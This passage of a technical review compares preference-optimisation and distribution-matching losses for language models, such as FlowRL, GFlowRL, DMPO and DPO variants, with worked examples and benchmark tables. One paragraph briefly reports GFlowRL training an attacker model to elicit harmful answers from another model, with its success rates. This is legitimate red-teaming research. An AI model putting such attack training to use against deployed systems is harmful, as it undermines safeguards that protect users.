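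For example, suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.3 to correct solution A, 0.1 to correct solution B and 0.6 to wrong answer C, and training has moved the policy to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. At β = 0.5 the target is 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17, so B is too rare and C too common. A group of four answers sampled from the policy contains A twice, B once and C once. The table shows how strongly each method pushes each answer up or down, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

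| | A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| GRPO, no KL term | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| KL penalty subtracted from the reward | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.34 | −0.32 |
| Trajectory balance | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.67 | −0.63 |
| DPG | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.76 | −0.52 |
| GRPO with its usual KL term | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Without a KL term, GRPO weights all three correct answers equally, so A gains twice because it appears twice. Trajectory balance, with log Z estimated from the group, raises only B. But subtracting a KL penalty from the reward gives the same pushes at exactly half the size, and an optimiser that rescales gradients would be almost unaffected by the factor of two. DPG differs more, partly because the four samples give an estimate of 4.19 for Z, when its true value is 3.56.

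The last row differs because of GRPO's KL term, as *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out. GRPO usually adds π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1 to its loss. The average of this term is reverse KL, but GRPO differentiates it with the samples held fixed, which gives the gradient of forward KL from the reference model to the policy. GRPO with this term therefore has a different optimum from the usual target, so comparing it with FlowRL tests two penalties as well as two losses.

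### What FlowRL changes in practice

A sum of log-probabilities over thousands of tokens gives very large gradients, so FlowRL divides both log-probabilities by the length of the answer. It also rescales the rewards in each group to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies them by 15. This multiplier is β in FlowRL, the inverse of β here. Finally, FlowRL uses a clipped weight to correct for answers that a slightly older policy generated.

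Dividing by length makes the target far sharper. In an appendix to their follow-up paper, *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that if every answer has length L, the effective multiplier is L times the nominal one. For 1,000-token answers, a multiplier of 15 becomes 15,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.00007. GX-Chen and colleagues already consider a β of 0.001 small enough to cause collapse, so FlowRL's greater variety cannot come from a softer target.

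Training also stays far from this target. If half the answers in a group are correct, the reward terms are +15 and −15. If a 1,000-token answer has become a thousand times more likely than under the reference model, its log-ratio divided by length is only 0.007. That is too small to matter next to the reward, so each update is close to an ordinary policy-gradient step on normalised rewards. Any gain over GRPO probably comes from details of the estimator, such as how the method weights and clips whole answers. Zhu and colleagues' ablation supports this. Removing the correction for older answers lowered FlowRL's average on mathematics from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's 32.5%.

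### Removing the learned constant

Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's predicted log Z with random noise of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%, and they conclude that the network that predicts log Z contributes almost nothing. One simple explanation is that the rewards already average zero within each group, and an error of about 1 is small next to their scale of 15. With the 32-billion-parameter model, however, noise lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%, so the network may be of some use.

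FlowRL uses a network to estimate log Z, and its training is unstable. In one run of 421 steps, 55 had gradient norms above a million. GFlowRL drops the network. At the optimum, r/β minus the log-ratio equals log Z for every answer, so GFlowRL estimates log Z by averaging this quantity over the group. It also limits how far any one answer can be from balance, and accuracy fell by 3.9 points without this limit. Liu and colleagues say the limit leaves more room for pushing answers up than down, but in their printed formula the looser bound applies to answers that are too likely, which training pushes down.

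The next table combines results from the two papers. The mathematics score is the average accuracy over six benchmarks. Training started from Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for LiveCodeBench, a programming test. For the last column, a GPT model read 16 solutions to each competition problem and rated their variety from 1 (at least 14 use essentially the same approach) to 5 (no approach appears more than three times).

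| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, average attempt | LiveCodeBench, best of 16 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | not given |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 3.93 |

The differences in variety are large, but the judge rated correct and incorrect solutions together. On LiveCodeBench, repeated attempts did not help FlowRL more than the other methods, as they should have if the extra variety were useful. The best of 16 attempts beats the average attempt by 18.8 points for FlowRL, 19.4 for PPO, 19.6 for GRPO and 19.4 for GFlowRL. FlowRL's clearer gain is in single-attempt accuracy, but it is uneven. On the AMC competition benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model scored 10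 points below GRPO.

The accuracy gains also depend on settings. With a multiplier of 5 instead of 15, FlowRL averaged 31.3%, below both PPO and GRPO, which used standard recipes. GFlowRL's lead at 7 billion parameters is even harder to interpret. The PPO, GRPO and FlowRL figures in its paper match the earlier ones to the second decimal place, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. GFlowRL trained on 16 answers per question, whereas the earlier GRPO and FlowRL runs used eight.

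GFlowRL scales better than FlowRL, which failed to converge on two larger Qwen3 models that activate only part of the network for each token. On the 30-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL averaged 78.3% on mathematics, compared with 75.8% for GRPO and 74.5% before training. On the 235-billion-parameter model, it reached 83.4% after 30 steps, compared with 82.4% for GRPO after 100. Liu and colleagues do not report variety for these models.

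### Matching within the group

FlowRL still minimises reverse KL, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame for the loss of variety. They observe that maximising reward with no entropy term corresponds to a target with all its probability on the highest-reward answer. But a policy that matched this target under forward KL would be just as narrow, so their argument is better evidence against leaving out the entropy term than against reverse KL.

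DMPO adds a matching term to the GRPO loss. Within each group of answers, one softmax turns the rewards, divided by a temperature α, into target shares. Another softmax turns each answer's average log-probability per token into the policy's shares. The matching term is the average squared difference between the two sets of shares and does not use the reference model.

For the group above, with α = 0.5 and one-token answers, the target shares for A, A, B and C are 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.04, and the policy's shares are 0.38, 0.38, 0.06 and 0.19. Forward KL would push B up with a strength of 0.26. DMPO's squared difference pushes it up with a strength of only 0.010, because its gradient for each answer includes the policy's share of that answer as a factor. If B's probability fell to 0.001 and C's rose by the same amount, the forward KL push would grow to 0.32 and DMPO's would shrink to about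 0.0001. Li and colleagues chose the squared difference because its gradients stay bounded, but it lacks the strong push on good, nearly dropped answers that makes forward KL mode-covering.

Experiments tested DMPO on graph problems such as finding a short tour through many cities, which have many valid solutions but few good ones. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a heuristic solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision model for the graph problems with images and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics.

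| Method | Quality ratio, problems with images | Quality ratio, text problems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| ClipCov | 38.3 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| FlowRL | 38.9 | not given | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 43.1 | 43.9 | 44.5 |

FlowRL does worse than GRPO on mathematics in this comparison, although it did better in its own paper. The comparison used a different starting model and different training questions, which suggests that FlowRL's advantage depends on the set-up.

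DMPO's advantage depends on both parts of its loss. With the matching term alone, the quality ratio on problems with images was 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO's. The evidence on variety is indirect, because Li and colleagues did not count distinct solutions. When the model made 16 attempts, the quality ratio reached 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO, as one would expect if DMPO's attempts differed more in useful ways. But DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's during training, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident steps within varied solutions.

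### Dividing rewards by frequency

Inverse probability scaling changes the reward but not the GRPO loss. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the method estimates each outcome's probability by its frequency in the group and divides the reward by that estimate. In the example, A has a frequency of one half, and B and C of one quarter each, so the rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 become 2, 2, 4 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 2 gives pushes of 0, 0, +2 and −2. The pushes balance when probabilities are proportional to the rewards, not to their exponentials. In this example, A and B each end up with a probability of one half, even though the reference model favours A by three to one.

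Matching the distribution of rewards changes the training target itself, and it produced the largest gains in coverage. In the paper's experiment, Gemma-3 4B was trained on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. Coverage was the percentage of those answers that repeated sampling found. All three methods had a KL penalty.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
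|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures from a top view | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean formulas | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The causal graph result is the best of 15 combinations of group size and a floor on the estimated frequency. The lowest result was 17.6%, barely above GRPO. In a drug-design test, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established reinforcement learning method. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,580, compared with 418.

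The method only works if outcomes repeat. Four long essays will all differ, so each has a frequency of one quarter and every reward is multiplied by four. GRPO's normalisation then removes that factor, so the method changes nothing. To apply it to essays, someone must first decide which ones count as the same outcome, as a program does for graphs and molecules.

### Would an entropy bonus or a KL penalty do as well?

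The paper on inverse probability scaling claims that maximizing expected reward inevitably causes collapse, regardless of any entropy bonus or KL penalty. But its proof covers only the objective without those terms, and adding either one keeps every answer's probability above zero under the optimal policy.

The experiments don't establish whether distribution matching keeps more variety than reward maximisation with a well-tuned KL or entropy term. Liu and colleagues list KL and entropy coefficients of zero for GFlowRL, FlowRL and GRPO, and Li and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for every method. ClipCov, a baseline in the DMPO tests, comes closest to a competing regulariser because it restricts the updates that reduce entropy most. The baselines in the HypoSpace tests had a KL penalty, but the paper reports no search over its strength.

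A fair baseline would need tuning for each task. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), Gai, Zeng and colleagues subtracted γ log π₀(y) from the reward, which favours answers that are rare under the reference model. This bonus helped on Countdown, an arithmetic game with many solutions, but did worse than plain GRPO on MATH500. Reversing its sign had the opposite effects. They relate this pattern to the number of correct solutions per problem, because a bonus for rare answers also rewards rare mistakes.

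They therefore give the bonus only to correct answers, which changes the target odds between A and B from 3 to 3^(1 − γ/β), or 1.7 when γ = β/2. Like MARA, the reward adjustment from GX-Chen and colleagues, this works inside ordinary KL-regularised training. For wrong answers, the full method adds a term proportional to the answer's log-probability, which lowers the reward most for improbable mistakes. The full method improved results for both single and repeated attempts on every dataset and model they tested. A special matching loss is therefore not the only way to keep correct answers varied.

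Gai and colleagues also describe a limit that affects every method in this section. A reward can raise an answer's probability only if the policy samples that answer. In 16 samples, a correct solution with probability 0.3 appears at least once 99.7% of the time, but one with probability 0.01 appears only 15% of the time.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles with checkable answers. Li and colleagues describe subjective and learned rewards as an open problem for DMPO. The closest test used GFlowRL to train an attacker to elicit harmful answers, with a model judging success. The attacker succeeded 82.5% and 79.5% of the time on two benchmarks, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the best earlier method, while FlowRL failed to converge. The test did not measure variety. For ordinary chat, the closest result comes from MARA,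 where training with a learned reward model led to more varied wording but not more varied meaning.

The transfer may be difficult because preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels in targets based on exp(r/β), but not in inverse probability scaling. In the three-answer example from earlier sections, with rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 0, inverse probability scaling gives target probabilities of 0.48, 0.52 and 0. Adding 5 to every reward changes them to 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

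Reward models also rarely give two replies exactly the same reward, and FlowRL's normalisation could magnify the small differences between equally good replies. If all eight replies in a group are about equally good, their rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes trivial differences about as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

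## Which losses do better in head-to-head tests?

New losses usually beat DPO in their inventors' own tests. When one team trains many losses and tunes each one, most of that lead disappears, and β or the training schedule can matter more than the choice of loss.

### The inventors' own results

| Loss | Starting model | Preference data | Test, with GPT-4 as judge | New loss | DPO | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
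| AOT, unpaired (2024) | Merlinite-7B | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | 31.3 | 27.4 | +3.9 |
| AOT, paired (2024) | Merlinite-7B | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 27.4 | +2.5 |
| EXO (2024) | Pythia 2.8B | HH, helpfulness | Against the supervised model | 73.0 | 58.0 | +15.0 |
| f-PO (2024) | Pythia 2.8B | HH, helpfulness | Against the supervised model | 80.5 | 58.0 | +22.5 |
| f-PO (2024) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts, new answers | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 45.3 | 40.3 | +5.0 |

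All scores are win rates in percent. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4's answers to 805 questions, so they are not comparable with win rates over the supervised model. These results are two years old and come from small models, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest.

The table omits two later methods. BPO (2025) beat DPO on both win rate and variety in its inventors' tests, and PLOT (2026) is added to losses such as DPO, so it does not compete with them. The table also overstates f-PO's lead, which shrank from 22.5 points to 4 when Kim and colleagues retrained both methods.

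AOT's lead over DPO depends heavily on the judge. Melnyk and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B as a judge to save money, and with it they repeated each method's training and testing four times. KTO, one of their baselines, learns from single answers marked good or bad.

| Method | GPT-4 judge | Llama 3 judge | Llama 3 judge, mean of four runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.4 | 48.1 | 0.35 |
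| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 1.23 |

Both judges rank the methods in the same order, but unpaired AOT leads DPO by 3.9 points with GPT-4 and by 11.6 with Llama 3. IPO almost ties with DPO under GPT-4 but beats it by 6.5 points over the four runs with Llama 3. IPO uses a squared loss and no sorting, so if Llama 3 is the better judge, a squared loss achieves most of AOT's improvement over DPO without optimal transport. Paired AOT leads IPO by 1.1 points, which is within the noise, and unpaired AOT leads it by 2.4 points, or about three standard errors.

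With four other starting models, the better version of AOT beat DPO by 2.7 to 6.5 points, again with Llama 3 as judge. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the Merlinite models trained with AOT and DPO scored within about a point of each other. Any improvement from AOT was mostly in the style or helpfulness of open-ended answers.

The largest margins in the first table come from GPT-4's judgments on only 100 prompts. If we treat the runs as independent, EXO's 15-point lead over DPO is a little more than twice its standard error, and f-PO's 7.5-point lead over EXO is 1.3 times its standard error. On summarisation, f-PO scored 84%, EXO 83% and DPO 57% when trained on pairs. These results are decent evidence that f-PO and EXO beat DPO at the β used, but little evidence that f-PO beats EXO.

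The figures for training on several scored answers are also inconsistent. Han and colleagues report summarisation win rates of 87.5% for f-PO and 84.5% for EXO, and say they took the baselines from Ji and colleagues. But Ji and colleagues' own figure for EXO is 88.5%, which would put EXO ahead of f-PO.

### How much of f-PO's benchmark gain comes from SimPO?

Han and colleagues' main benchmark runs used the score from SimPO, whose loss is

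−log σ(β × [a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] − γ),

where a(y) is an answer's average log-probability per token and γ is a margin that the preferred answer should exceed. The fair baseline for f-PO is therefore SimPO, which has the same score with the ordinary logistic curve. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | f-PO | α in f-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 0.99 |
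| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 0.99 |

On average, f-PO scores 6.3 points higher than DPO, and SimPO alone accounts for 5.0 of those points. The remaining 1.3 are hard to attribute to the divergence, because at α = 0.99 the loss curve is almost identical to DPO's. On Arena-Hard, f-PO beat SimPO by 4.8 points with the Llama base model, but the other three differences were half a point or less, and SimPO was ahead in one of them.

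Picking the best of several results could produce a gain of this size. Han and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the SimPO paper and reported their own best result over a range of α. If they tried five equally good values, and repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, we would expect the best result to be about 1.2 points above the average by luck alone.

These runs also tell us little about distribution matching, because without a reference model the policy is no longer being fitted to π₀ exp(r/β)/Z.

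### What a judge's preference for length can do

AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 has a length-adjusted score. Han and colleagues' baselines for Mistral-7B-Instruct show how much the adjustment matters. These baselines include contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which is unrelated to the constrained method with the same initials.

| Method | Raw win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
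|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| f-PO | 35.8 | 32.9 | 21.5 |

Contrastive preference optimisation beats DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but loses to it by 3.0 points after the adjustment. On Arena-Hard, where the table gives only raw win rates, it beats every other method. Researchers could therefore support either ranking by choosing which benchmark to report.

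A win rate is also based on one answer per question, so it doesn't measure variety between answers. A loss could keep several good answers likely, as forward KL is supposed to do, without improving results on these benchmarks.

### Eight losses with β and the learning rate tuned

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained the same supervised model on the same preference pairs with each of eight losses. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, then compared the best results. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

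Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, whose score is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), with p the answer's average probability per token. The other four are pointwise. They push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, whatever the gap between them. (One of these, Cal-DPO, is a hybrid that adds two pointwise terms to a pairwise one.)

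ORPO was designed to replace supervised fine-tuning, with an imitation term in its loss and no β. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B trained this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8%. When they ran supervised fine-tuning first and then used only ORPO's preference term, it reached 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. The original ORPO had trailed DPO by almost nine points because of the training schedule.

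Adding β helped even more with ASFT, a pointwise loss that uses the same log-odds score as ORPO. On summarising Reddit posts, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4 points, far more than the difference between any two tuned losses in the study.

The next table shows win rates for summaries from Llama 3.2 3B and Arena-Hard answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It also shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

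| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
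| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | pairwise | not tested | not tested | 26.7 | 28.4 |

No pairwise loss is clearly the best. SimPO scores 2.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, but their confidence intervals of about two points either way overlap, and SimPO scores lower than DPO on mathematics at both model sizes. On summaries, seven of the eight losses score within 2.4 points of each other.

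Pairwise losses beat pointwise ones in several settings. On Arena-Hard with the 8B model, the pairwise losses averaged 20.1% and the pointwise losses 15.3%, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and for the 8B model the actual division gave the largest gap on every metric, which gives a p-value of 1/70 ≈ 0.014. With the 3B model, the results were mixed.

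Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by noting that shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of scores for each prompt. They expect this to matter at intermediate difficulty, when the model has enough capacity to adjust the levels but not enough to learn the hard pairs as well. They also tested the idea on small artificial networks. The explanation is plausible, but it could fit many results because it is hard to say in advance which tasks are intermediate.

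A pointwise loss can also be lowest at probabilities that no policy can have. In the three-answer example at β = 1, with all pairs equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 64% and C 26%. A pointwise logistic loss on the log-ratio is lowest when each answer's probability ratio π/π₀ equals its odds of winning. That would require probabilities of 0.76, 0.53 and 0.07, which add up to 1.36. The policy can therefore only approximate them, whereas the target minimizes the pairwise loss exactly.

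This result complicates the case against margin losses. Pointwise losses directly resist a fall in the preferred answer's probability, which DPO permits, yet they scored lower or no better on most of these tests. The unpaired version of AOT departs from this pattern. It compares scores across prompts, so it is sensitive to each prompt's level, but it beat both DPO and paired AOT on four of the five models that Melnyk and colleagues tried.

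The forward KL version of f-DPO is the only loss in the table that changes the penalty's divergence. It trails DPO by 3.4 points at 7B and 4.4 at 14B, in line with the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found on HH. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it less than DPO. At 14B, they tried only one learning rate for it, 5 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The other losses were not tuned quite equally either. On Mistral 7B, the team tried eleven values of β for ORPO and six for DPO, then chose the best settings using the same benchmarks they reported, which favours losses with more attempts. Averaging each loss's three best settings still left every pairwise loss ahead of every pointwise one at 8B, so the main result does not depend on one lucky run.

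### Twenty losses with little tuning

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested more losses but did not tune them individually. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs of model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, with five runs for each of 20 losses. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. DPO averaged 49.8%, compared with 53.9% for ORPO, the highest score, and 38.2% for SimPO, the lowest.

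Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point, but the experiment is not strong enough to support that conclusion. After correcting for 19 comparisons, a variant would need a lead of about six points to pass the significance threshold, if its runs vary as much as DPO's (a standard deviation of 2.3 points). ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would fall short of that but may well be real.

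The five runs may not be independent. A software fault kept the training data in the same order whatever the random seed. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with the same training loss, although the reported accuracies still vary. After fixing the fault, Li retrained a few methods three times each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6, so IPO does seem better at that setting.

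The comparison used β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, which was a poor choice for SimPO. With γ = 0.5, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by γ/β = 5 to clear the margin, so its tokens have to be about 150 times as probable on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best γ/β ratio on Mistral 7B was 0.5, which requires them to be only 1.6 times as probable. SimPO's last place is therefore weak evidence against the loss.

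With 7 billion parameters and the same setting, however, SimPO came first:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Part of this reversal comes from formatting. The test counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form, and SimPO's answers at 7B followed that form especially well. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights, but a check at 3B found that this made little difference. A ranking of losses from a small model is a poor guide to their ranking on a larger one.

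EXO is the only loss in Li's list that shares its name with a distribution-matching method. It averaged 47.5%, which is 2.2 points below DPO and well within the noise. But Li describes EXO as "exponentiated gradient" and groups it with data augmentation, neither of which fits Ji and colleagues' reverse KL loss, so Li may have implemented something else. Li labels AlphaPO an α-divergence method, but it reshapes SimPO's score. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tested AOT, f-PO, BPO or PLOT, or measured variety.

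### Settings and data

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best with a β of 0.003 for chat with the 8B model, 0.05 for summaries and 0.1 for mathematics with the 7B model. SimPO's best values ranged from 0.5 to 20. A comparison that uses the same β for every loss, as Li's did, therefore partly measures how well each loss suits that value. The AOT experiments fixed β at 0.01. On the same preference dataset, DPO did best at 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 with Mistral 7B, so a lower β might have narrowed AOT's lead.

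Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, similarly found that performance depended strongly on β and the learning rate, using a dense grid of DPO runs on one family of models. The best values had to be found separately for each model, dataset and test. Loss on held-out pairs correlated only weakly with benchmark results, although the usual shortcut is to choose the setting where this loss is lowest.

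The choice of rejected answers can matter as much as the loss. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), models learned to write reviews in the style of particular Amazon users. In a preliminary test, none of IPO, KTO, ORPO and a fourth variant consistently improved on DPO. But with DPO, replacing machine-written rejected answers with other users' real reviews raised the word overlap with the user's true review from 33.2% to 36.0%.

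Another way to change the data is to train on answers newly sampled from the policy. Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that preference fine-tuning should use these on-policy answers even when they are suboptimal. In Li's experiments, a version of GRPO that sampled new solutions throughout training reached 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5B model, 8.9 points above DPO. With the 0.5B model, it scored 1.5 points below DPO, presumably because a model that small writes too few correct solutions to learn from, and it used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods. The advantage at 1.5B did not carry over to the harder MATH problems, where five methods, including DPO and SimPO, all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%.

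### What published recipes use

Teams that publish their training recipes, such as the Olmo 3 team, have mostly stayed close to DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, uses length-normalised DPO, as Lambert and colleagues recommend in their 2025 recipe for the open Tülu models. Shopee's Compass-v3, which uses transport-based token weights, is an exception.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. Most of the models in *When Data is the Algorithm* used β = 5, which looks enormous beside the values above. For two answers of 500 tokens, however, it amounts to ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. When the lengths differ, the loss has a different optimum, proportional to no fixed power of exp(r):

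π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(|y| × (r(x, y) − c(x))/β),

where |y| is the answer's length and c(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer of 1,000 tokens moves twice as far from the reference model, in log-probability, as one of 500 tokens with the same reward. The recipe thus gives up the exact target of KL-regularised reward maximisation in order to control the effect of length.

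These choices are weak evidence about which loss is best. A team may keep DPO because tested code exists and a new loss would require another search over β and the learning rate. Olmo 3 also goes through reinforcement learning after DPO, so the quality of the finished model is not a measure of how much the preference loss contributed.
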